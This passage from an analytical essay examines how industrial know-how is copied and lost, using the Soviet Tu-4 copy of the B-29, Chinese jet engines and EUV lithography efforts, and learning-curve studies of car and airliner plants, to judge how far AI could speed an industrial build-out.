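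The first two years could matter more. New Soviet machines supplied without training brought no clear increase in output during that time, and two years is a long wait for a return on an investment in an economy meant to double every year or so.

China's problem was partly a shortage of teachers. According to Soviet records, 5,092 technical personnel worked in China between 1952 and 1959, while the 156 Projects employed about 5.5 million people. An expert who had learned to run one type of furnace could not easily help at a plant that used a different type. Copies of a trained AI would ease that kind of shortage.

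## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber and later attempts to copy aircraft

In the 1940s, Soviet engineers copied the American B-29, the most advanced heavy bomber of the Second World War. They had three working aircraft, but unlike the Chinese steelworkers of the 1950s, who had Soviet blueprints, they had no drawings from the manufacturer, Boeing, and could not visit its factories. Their copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew less than two years after Stalin ordered it.

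### From stranded bombers to a production line

The United States had refused to supply B-29s to its Soviet ally. In 1944, during the war against Japan, three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them all. On 22 June 1945 it launched a programme to copy the B-29 under the designer Andrei Tupolev, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*, which relies largely on the writings of Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber. Tupolev would have preferred to finish his own bomber, which he thought could fly further with a heavier load.

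His team dismantled one B-29 in a Moscow hangar, kept another on the ground for reference and left the third to the test pilots. As each part came off, engineers numbered, photographed, measured and weighed it, and analysed its material. They recorded about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. They also had several manuals from the aircraft and others that Soviet intelligence had collected. The manuals probably helped them more with understanding the bomber's systems than with making the parts.

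The aluminium skin was an immediate problem because its standard thickness was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm), which Soviet mills could not roll. A flat panel's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness, so a 1.5 mm sheet would be about 16% less stiff than the original, while a 1.8 mm sheet would be 13% heavier. Engineers therefore had to work out how strong each part needed to be and choose a metric sheet to suit. They used sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 mm thick, and the finished bomber weighed only about 1% more than a B-29. Smithsonian magazine reports that Tupolev kept the American units on the drawings to save time, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes draughtsmen converting them to metric.

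Many of the materials were also new to Soviet industry. Chemists could find out what a plastic, synthetic fabric or lubricant contained, but someone still had to learn how to make it. Tupolev spread the work over 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes. Each ministry involved appointed an official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain late or faulty parts to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. A coordinator filled out four cards for every part on order, and an exhibition at Tupolev's offices displayed the parts, their deadlines and the names of the managers responsible.

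Stalin insisted on an exact copy because one change could force many others. His rule resembled Intel's Copy Exactly. The team reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage, and Kerber later explained that copying such details protected the team from accusations of disobedience. Tupolev got permission to depart from the original for more important parts. He used a Soviet engine, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, and replaced the American machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon.

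Soviet industry could not make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* adds that the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes in 1946.

The first Tu-4 left the factory in Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August, and Western observers at first took them for the stranded B-29s. By 1950 the air force had nine regiments with 32 bombers each, and Soviet factories eventually built about 850.

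Early Tu-4s were unreliable. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control, de-icing systems failed and landing gear jammed. One test pilot ordered his crew to bail out because of an engine fire, and nine of the eleven had jumped before the fire went out. In CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the museum director Vladimir Rigmant joked that the Soviet engines had caught fire just as well as the American ones. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) includes an informant's account of workers fitting engines, guns and landing gear outdoors in 1949, which CIA analysts suspected was due to a shortage of parts or missed production schedules.

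Copying seems to have saved more time in design than in debugging. The B-29 took about 20 months from its first flight to its first combat mission. The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947 and became operational during 1948 and 1949, so this stage was probably no faster, even though its builders knew the design worked. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviets, because the Americans were at war and sent the B-29 into combat before fixing its engines.

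### What the engineers could measure

A finished aircraft reflects its designers' decisions, including those they never wrote down. Tupolev's team could copy the shape of a bracket without knowing which failed versions had led Boeing to it. If the length of a hose mattered and nobody at Boeing had realised, the copy would still have a hose of the right length. Measuring a product can therefore recover unwritten knowledge, and even variables nobody had recognised, if they affect its shape or composition.

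Examining a finished product reveals much less about conditions in the factory. The rival's tap water in the casting example would leave little or no trace in the pump housing. The B-29's transparent nose curved in two directions at once, and according to an account published by the Cold War Museum, a weaker source than the others, pilots complained that the Tu-4's version distorted their view. Engineers could easily measure the curves, but they couldn't learn from the measurements how to form the plastic without spoiling it. The tyres may have posed a similar problem, or Soviet plants may have lacked large enough moulds and presses.

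The most surprising success was the gun-aiming system. Gunners sat at windows and controlled turrets elsewhere on the aircraft through analogue computers, which Western observers believed Soviet industry could not make. The system may have been easier to copy than it looked, because engineers can trace a circuit wire by wire and test each component, but they can't tell from a finished tyre how hot the mould was.

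Soviet industry also had relevant experience. It had led the world in building large bombers in the early 1930s and had built simpler warplanes by the tens of thousands. It had made American Wright engines under licence for years, and the ASh-73TK engine descended from them, so Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine. Tupolev's deputy, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet adaptations of an American Vultee aircraft. Thousands of factory workers still had to learn new skills, but they could learn from experienced colleagues.

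Fear of Beria and long hours also contributed. Staff worked 12 to 14 hours a day, sometimes with one day off a month. An AI could work through the night without being threatened, and it could probably do most of the drawing and scheduling far faster than Tupolev's staff. According to CBS News, the design work took the first year and production began in the second. Even if AI had eliminated the design work, the first flight would still have come about a year after the order, and the aircraft would still have needed debugging.

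### Why copying may have become harder

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become too complex for a latecomer to copy quickly. A successful copier needs "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled people and experience required to use somebody else's design. It also needs the original maker's know-how, which they think has become more tacit and more widely spread across organisations. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. A defector from the F-35 team could therefore take only a tiny part of its knowledge.

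They support this with counts of components: hundreds in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29 already had about 105,000 parts in 1944, so the counts may rest on different definitions, and the growth since the Tu-4 may be only about threefold. Software has grown much more, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Tolerances have also tightened. Three screw heads that protrude less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

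Factories have also become more specialised. A car plant in the First World War could switch to making aircraft engines, and the same machine tools could make sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By the late Cold War, Soviet spies could obtain information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The obstacle in that case was a lack of equipment rather than of tacit knowledge.

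Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison between two rising powers. Germany copied Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship before the First World War, and China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with its J-20. The Tu-4 is a useful third case.

| | German battleships | Soviet Tu-4 | Chinese J-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model | *Dreadnought* (1906) | B-29 | F-22 |
| Working original to take apart | No | Yes | No |
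| Other help | Little, and German officials ignored some of it | Manuals, licensed engines | Stolen files, a crashed F-117, Russian engines |
| Time taken | 3 to 5 years | Under 2 years to first flight, 3 to 4 to service | About 20 years to service |

Germany's ships became roughly equal to Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45% of British ones. China had far more foreign information than Germany had, including about 50 terabytes that hackers took from American military servers, but by 2019 its J-20 fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 in several respects. The F-22 had taken about 20 years to develop, so China saved little or no time by developing its fighter later.

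Complexity is a plausible explanation, but the cases differ in other ways. German steelmakers already made some of the world's best armour plate, while China in the 1990s was building fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China also never had an F-22 to dismantle. Stolen files may be a poor substitute, because they leave out any details of the aircraft that whoever wrote them didn't think worth recording. China's copies of Russian fighters are a fairer test, because China had the originals and, for one of them, a licence and Russian instructors. China built those aircraft, but at one point its engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, against 400 for the Russian model. The problems were worst in parts whose performance depended most on how the factory made them.

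Gilli and Gilli also cite an American study which estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what the government had paid for the original aircraft. This is good evidence that having the drawings and the right sort of industry is not enough. But the estimate presumably covered new tooling and replacements for obsolete parts as well as lost know-how, so we can't tell from it how much of the cost was due to lost know-how alone.

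Horowitz and Pasandideh replied to Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal, *International Security*. In The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019), the defence scholar Robert Farley thought the argument had enormous implications if it was right, but objected that China trailed only the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that warfare demands near-perfection. They wrote that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that is the risk on each flight, an aircraft that flies 200 times a year has an 18% chance of engine failure within the year.

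This reply is strong for fighters, but Farley's objection is stronger for AI-directed scale-up, because a steelworks or robot factory can be useful without beating the best in the world. The Tu-4 would have failed Gilli and Gilli's test, since it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission, but it still gave the Soviet Union a strategic bomber force within about four years.

Gilli and Gilli doubted that computers would overcome the problem. McDonnell Douglas had to fall back on flight tests when simulations failed to predict a fault in its F/A-18 fighter, and Gilli and Gilli thought that AI too could only complement human creativity and intuition. That judgement dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about present systems. The need for flight tests is a better reason for caution, because it comes from gaps in what anyone could calculate in advance.

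### What a turbine blade hides

Jet engines are the clearest example of the limits of measurement. The blades just behind the combustion chamber spin in gas hotter than their melting point, and in an airliner they may have to last 30,000 hours. Ordinary cast metal consists of many small crystals, and blades used to crack along the boundaries between them, so manufacturers now cast each blade as a single crystal.

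*Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* (Japi, 2026) describes how a foundry casts a blade as a single crystal. The foundry cools the molten alloy in one direction, so that crystals grow along the mould instead of starting everywhere at once. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom, the grain selector, lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows until it fills the mould. A slight disturbance, an impurity or some dissolved gas can start a second crystal and ruin the blade.

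An engineer can measure a finished blade's shape, identify the metals in its alloy, X-ray its cooling passages and determine its crystal orientation. The grain selector is missing, because the foundry has cut it off. The engineer also cannot tell from the blade how quickly the foundry withdrew it from the furnace, how steeply the temperature fell along the mould, what the mould was made of, or how many castings failed. A copier therefore knows what to make, but has to find the settings by casting blades and inspecting them.

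Japi puts the yield of established manufacturers at 50 to 70% and expects a newcomer to spend years in the "low tens", though he gives no source for these figures. A foundry with a 60% yield has to cast 100 blades to get a ring of 60, and one with a 15% yield has to cast 400. A government that badly wants fighter engines can pay for the extra 300, so low yield is mainly a problem of expense, provided that inspectors catch the bad blades. Subtle flaws that pass inspection and shorten the engine's life are more serious.

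In the 1970s, China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans, the type of jet engine that modern fighters and airliners use. It worked on its own engines for decades afterwards, and spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, according to Gilli and Gilli. The engine planned for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later an anonymous source said engineers still had not found the main cause of its problems. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s at the Zhuhai air show flew with Russian engines.

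### Chinese engines in 2026

China has since made a lot of progress. On 7 December 2026 its state engine maker, AECC, unveiled a high-thrust military turbofan called the Tianshan. Sun (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, describes it as an entirely Chinese design with single-crystal blades and says its overall performance is advanced by international standards. The foundries have evidently learned to cast such blades. However, thrust and materials are easier to advertise than reliability, and observers can't tell from a display engine what the production yield is or how many hours the engine can run between overhauls.

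Civil engines offer better evidence, because regulators test them. AECC's AES100, a small engine for helicopters and similar aircraft, has Chinese certificates for its design and production (Global Times, *China's homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF*, 2026). The larger CJ-1000A, for China's C919 airliner, has finished most of its certification tests. Yu's *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (2026) gives 2027 or 2028 as the hoped-for approval date. Test flights on the C919 would follow, so the airliner, in passenger service since 2023, still depends on imported LEAP-1C engines.

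Missing know-how explains only part of the wait. Regulators require engine trials with ice, water and birds, and fitting a new engine to an approved airliner means rechecking the wings, structure and flight controls. For years China could also buy good engines from Russia and the West, so it had less reason to use its own inferior ones. The United States briefly stopped exporting the LEAP-1C in 2025, which gave China a stronger reason to finish its own engine.

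A build-out of factories and robots would not need fighter engines, but it might need gas turbines for its power stations, and the most efficient of those use similar blades. An AI could plan casting trials well and learn from every scrapped blade. Endurance tests would be harder to speed up. Running one engine continuously for 30,000 hours takes almost three and a half years. Engineers can shorten such tests by using harsher conditions, but they first have to know which conditions wear the blade out in the same way as normal use.

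## China's attempt to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

China's engine makers could buy foreign engines and take them apart, but extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips, are harder to obtain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. China has instead hired former ASML engineers, so its programme is a test of how much know-how experienced people can carry to a rival organisation.

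### How the machine works

In lithography, light transfers a circuit pattern from a template, the mask, to a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and so can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. Chipmakers instead expose the wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history of the technology from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV light but only nine with EUV.

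To make EUV light, lasers hit 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second and turn them into plasma at about 200,000°C. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, guided by mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror also absorbs some of the light. If each reflected 70%, ten in a row would pass on less than 3%, so the source has to be very powerful.

The mirrors also have to be so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. But they think the hardest part is getting everything to work together. The laser gives off heat and the fast-moving mask causes vibration, while other parts must hold their positions to within less than an atom's width. Even passing traffic can disturb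 the machine. ASML learned to manage all this over decades of tests, breakdowns and joint work with suppliers, which is why much of its know-how is organisational.

### Why ASML has no competitors

ASML reportedly makes only 15% of each machine itself, and about 5,000 suppliers provide the rest. ASML's former competitors, Canon and Nikon of Japan, led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

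Missing know-how was only one of the Japanese firms' problems. American national laboratories did much of the early research, with funding from Intel and other chipmakers, and the US government prevented the Japanese firms from licensing the results, but ASML was able to join the project in 1999. Nikon also spent years on a rival method that used electron beams. Developing EUV became so expensive that in 2012 ASML needed $6 billion in commitments from Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

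EUV lithography took much longer to develop than the industry expected. The American research consortium planned to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004. In 2005, a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and a research centre in New York State used one to make the first test chips in 2008. The first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, after ASML and its suppliers had made the light source good enough.

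ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, but according to VerWey, that was when it assigned a small team to start building one. By VerWey's dates, going from prototype to volume use took 13 years instead of 18.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The report, republished by Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relied largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. Its builders had failed to match that size and made the prototype much larger to get more power.

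The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. In 2019 China had begun offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, was among those who came. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters' sources believed that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The laser builders Collins studied had similarly needed help from someone who had already built a laser of that kind.

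The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates took apart components of EUV and DUV machines and tried to reassemble them. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who succeeded got a bonus. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the team could not obtain mirrors like those of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. An institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

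Sceptics, such as Tom's Hardware in *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*, pointed out that a machine assembled from disparate parts was not fit for manufacturing. This is consistent with the Reuters account, whose sources called the machine crude.

### Developments in 2026

The prototype still had no chips to its name in August, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

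The origin of the EUV components is the least certain part of the Reuters account. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). ASML replied that it had never delivered an EUV machine to China, or any component designed specifically for one (trend.at, *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück*, 2026). Some industry observers ridiculed the American suspicion because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing (Liu, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, 2026). ASML's inventory lists 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in mainland China (凤凰网, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026).

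ASML's denial and the Reuters account can both be true. ASML can vouch for its own deliveries but not for everything that later happened to its suppliers' parts, and an inventory of machines doesn't include loose components. The builders therefore probably worked from separate parts, whereas Tupolev had three complete bombers.

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Its output was only 15 watts, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States to ease its export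 restrictions. Ahn also recalled the excitement about a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago, but had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

China has since made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In July it began producing immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the pattern by passing light through a layer of water, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The leading Chinese DUV machine also depends on Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

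Most forecasts put a competitive Chinese EUV machine more than a decade away. The head of Zeiss thinks China is about 15 years behind (Rahmoune, 2026, *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimates that the lack of EUV has left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind (凤凰网, 2026, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*). Fouquet wants to keep selling older machines to China, so he has an interest in making the gap sound wide enough for those sales to seem safe. Low, Turner and Dean, who don't sell the machines, use ASML's history as their reference and expect China to produce EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s (2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

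| Milestone | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Work towards a prototype begins | 2001 | About 2019 |
| First prototype | 2006 | Early 2025 |
| First chips from a prototype | 2008 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (insiders' estimate) |
| Machines in commercial use | 2019 | Late 2030s (forecast by Low and colleagues) |

China took about as long as ASML to build a prototype. It already knew that EUV works, but it lacked ASML's open access to suppliers and American research. If China takes 13 years to get from prototype to commercial use, as ASML did, it will reach commercial use in 2038. The 2030 target is only for the first working chips, a stage ASML reached 11 years before commercial use.

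### What held the programme back and where AI could help

Several obstacles have slowed the Chinese programme, and only some of them come from a lack of know-how. Nobody has tried to build an EUV machine with an AI in charge, so the judgements below about what AI could do are inferences.

Hands-on skill matters most once the machines are running. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, including TSMC's, and each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues mention one who noticed by touch that a cooling hose was slightly warped. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped. An AI could have a sensor fitted to the hose, but only after somebody realised that hoses can fail this way. The AI's technicians would also need practice handling the parts. Good instructions from the AI could shorten their training, but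 probably couldn't eliminate it.

The lack of organisational know-how is a bigger obstacle, and AI might help with it the most. Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams from knowing what the others are doing, for secrecy. This is a serious handicap, because vibration from one team's component may blur another team's pattern. An AI that could read every team's data might find such connections quickly. It could also interview all the ASML veterans and combine what they know, but some pieces may be missing because ASML restricts EUV information even among its own staff.

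Gaining experience of running the machines is harder to speed up. ASML's 314 machines together accumulate up to 314 years of operation every year. A fault that occurs on average once in ten years of operation would appear about 31 times a year across them, while a laboratory with one prototype would wait ten years, on average, to see it once. Reasoning could predict some of these faults, and harsh tests could trigger others sooner, but an EUV machine also has to run steadily for months, which takes months to prove.

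Secrets are probably easier for an AI with strong reasoning to overcome. ASML guards its designs, and in 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. But EUV researchers published papers and patents for decades. An AI that had read them could rediscover many of the withheld designs, especially since it would know that a solution exists.

China's lag in lithography comes partly from export controls rather than missing know-how. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7 nm chips with DUV machines, so its engineers can run a difficult process, but they are not allowed to buy better equipment. Fouquet's figure of 10 to 15 years is therefore not a measure of the time needed to learn a skill. ASML held nearly the whole Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years, and Chinese firms had little reason to develop their own machines until the controls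 began, which also made the work harder. An AI could design substitutes for some restricted parts, including the Nikon and Canon components in the prototype, but it would have to make each substitute work with the rest of the machine.

China can't buy the mirrors, and no Chinese supplier can make them. Even ASML can get some of them only from Zeiss, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Zeiss hosted an EUV workshop in 1995, so its lead rests on some 30 years of learning. An AI could plan the polishing and coating experiments well, but a mirror takes months to make. If each attempt took three months, a six-trial search like the one that found one cause among forty in the casting plant would take a year and a half. Making many mirrors in parallel would help if there were enough machines to polish and measure them.

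China would then need suppliers for everything used with the machine. A few Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, and two or three firms in the world make the blank masks. These suppliers have spent years adjusting their products to ASML's machines. A new photoresist can give off molecules that contaminate the machine's mirrors.

An AI-run industry that was free to buy from ASML would avoid nearly all of this but would still have to wait for deliveries. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. At that pace, ASML would take a little over two years to double its output, even though it already has the know-how. In Binder's simplest model, the whole economy doubles in 10.5 to 15 months. ASML could perhaps expand faster if its customers paid for it.

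### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the programme shows how hard know-how is to replace. China has spent at least six years on it, with generous funding, thousands of engineers and former ASML staff, but the programme has still produced no chips. Gilli and colleagues argue that hired engineers can at best help with particular components, because no individual knows how to make the whole machine work. TechSpot adds that ASML's partners hold much of the know-how, including the Belgian research centre imec, which no longer works with Chinese customers. This fits what two of the Gilli group argued about fighter aircraft in 2019, that complex technology is becoming harder to imitate.

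The project may instead show that experts and a determined state can rebuild know-how faster than outsiders expect. After the Dutch government blocked a shipment to China in November 2019, CSET's *The chip making machine at the center of Chinese dual use concerns* gave a Chinese company "little chance" of making an EUV machine in the foreseeable future, partly because of the tacit knowledge of ASML's employees. About five years later, a prototype was producing EUV light. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and that only the timeline was in question.

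The prototype is good evidence that veterans can save a newcomer years at the start, but only weak evidence that they can do so later. Making EUV light is an early step, and American researchers had built a prototype machine by 2004, 15 years before EUV chips went on sale. The slow progress since the Chinese prototype was built is also weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. ASML employed all its own experts and could buy from any supplier, but still needed 13 years after its first prototypes. It spent that time developing know-how that nobody had, some of which its former engineers can now pass on. If the Chinese prototype makes working chips by 2028, the second reading will look much stronger.

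An AI with no industrial experience would start without the veterans China hired. It could hire veterans too, but few people have built an EUV machine, and most of them still work for ASML and its suppliers.

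## How factories learn and forget: a car plant, an airliner and a lost material

The engineers who left ASML for Shenzhen took only part of the company's experience with them. Any factory's experience is split between its people and everything else, including its machines, settings, procedures and files. The split determines how much a plant loses when staff leave and how much an AI could store and copy to the next plant.

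### The learning curve

The first published case study of a learning curve, the fall in cost per unit as total output grows, came from aircraft production, which is also the subject of Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft needed less labour, material and overhead as output accumulated. The usual formula is

cost of unit *n* = cost of unit 1 × *n*^(−*b*)

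The larger *b* is, the faster the cost falls. Wright's estimates led engineers to treat a 20% fall with each doubling of total output as typical. In that case 2^(−*b*) is 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32. The tenth unit costs about 48% of the first, and the thousandth about 11%, so most of the saving comes early. After the thousandth unit, the plant has to make another thousand to cut the cost by a further 20%. If an AI learned ten times as much from each unit, as one Forethought author guessed, its costs on this curve would be roughly half those of a human-run plant with the same output.

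The formula contains only the number of units, so it can't show why costs fell. Suppose the casting plant halves its costs in a year. The sprayers may have become more skilful, an engineer may have fitted a better nozzle, or a manager may have dropped a bad ingot supplier. The curve would look the same in each case, but only the first improvement would disappear if all the sprayers resigned. Benkard suggests that learning comes mainly from engineers' constant small adjustments to the process in chemical and chip plants, and from workers repeating their tasks in aircraft and shipbuilding.

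Some of the improvement may come from early spending rather than from production. Jovanovic (1995) points out that firms spend heavily when they introduce a product, on training workers, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment running. The benefits last, so they can look like the result of accumulated output. Jovanovic still thought the number of examples made a strong case that learning by doing matters. An AI-directed build-out would benefit if much of the curve reflected early spending, because an AI could supply a new plant with a great deal of engineering effort in its first month, whereas learning from repetition has to wait until the plant has made the units.

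A change of workers at an otherwise unchanged plant can show where the learning is stored.

### A car plant that kept what its workers learned

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed data from a major carmaker's assembly plant to examine how learning at hundreds of separate processes along the line combined to improve the whole plant. Workers were important in acquiring the knowledge, but they did not retain most of it. Levitt and colleagues found this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

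In such a system, a fitter might notice that a door seal keeps slipping and report it. An engineer would then change the clip that holds the seal, building what the fitter learned into the part. From then on, anyone who fitted that door would get it right, even if they had never heard of the problem.

A second shift of new workers on the same line can show whether this has happened. The newcomers should begin with about as many defects as the first shift had on its first day if the skill is all in that shift's heads and hands, but close to the first shift's current level if the skill is in the clips, tools and instructions. Similarly, defects should jump when experienced workers are absent if the know-how is theirs, and hardly change if it is in the plant. The conclusions of Levitt and colleagues suggest that a car plant would cope well with both a new shift and absences.

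This is encouraging for AI-directed scale-up, because settings, tools and instructions are much easier to copy than people. But the plant belonged to a major carmaker, which already knew how to turn a worker's complaint into a better clip. A new firm might never record what the fitter had discovered. Car assembly also consists of many short tasks, so a single change can often fix a fault for good, whereas furnace crews face problems that vary more from day to day.

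The plant also needed its workers to learn, even though they did not keep most of the knowledge. If robots replaced them, something else would have to detect the slipping seal. Cameras could do this where engineers expected trouble, but a fitter may notice a problem that nobody told him to look for.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The company gave Benkard the hours its own workforce had spent on each one, which excluded work on large parts bought from subcontractors, such as the wing. For the first 112 aircraft, the hours followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first.

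If the curve had continued, the 224th aircraft would have taken about 158,000 hours. Instead the hours began to rise, and they peaked again in March 1980 at the 181st aircraft. The average over the whole programme was 381,500 hours.

Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed was losing experience. The market for airliners was volatile, and the company's output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. When it laid people off in a slump, it often could not get the same workers back. The union contract made the loss of experience worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs when business picked up and to displace junior colleagues when it declined. One vacancy could set off a chain of as many as ten moves, so even people who stayed often had to learn new jobs.

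To measure the loss, Benkard assumed that a fixed share of the plant's experience survives each month:

*E*(*t*) = *δ* × *E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

Here *E* is experience, counted in aircraft, *q* is the number of aircraft built in a month, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The ordinary learning curve assumes *δ* is 1. Benkard's best estimate was 0.96, so about 61% of the experience was left after a year. Doubling the surviving experience cut the hours per aircraft by 35 to 40%. On these figures, a one-year halt in production would raise the hours for the next aircraft by more than a third.

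Forgetting also limits how good a plant can become if it produces at a steady pace. Its experience stops growing when it loses as much each month as it adds. If *δ* is 0.96, that limit is 25 months' worth of output, so a plant that makes two aircraft a month would never have more than 50 aircraft's worth of experience.

Most earlier learning-curve data came from military production, where such losses are hard to see because output is usually steady. The same records could fit a plant that learns 20% per doubling and forgets nothing, or one that learns 25% and forgets 5%.

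In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the aircraft, the L-1011-500, with two fewer doors. The same plants built it, later on the same line, but only about 70% of the experience with the older versions carried over. The first L-1011-500 needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. Since so much experience failed to carry over even to a slightly different body, experience with airliners probably helps much less with, say, wind turbines.

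Benkard also used the model to estimate how Lockheed would have done with other production plans:

| Production plan | Average labour per aircraft |
|---|---|
| What Lockheed actually did | 381,500 hours |
| Steady 20 a year, same models | 385,100 hours |
| Steady 20 a year, one model | 373,700 hours |
| Steady 40 a year, one model | 324,600 hours |

Building one model twice as fast would have cut labour hours by about 13%, because less of the experience would have faded before the workers used it again. Steadier output alone would not have saved labour.

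### Other reasons why the hours might have risen

Neither a strike nor idle workers seems to explain the rise in hours per aircraft at Lockheed. The strike took place in the last three months of 1977, around the time the hours began to climb, but the company was building very few aircraft then, the settlement changed the contract little, and the hours peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but the second peak in hours coincided with a peak in output.

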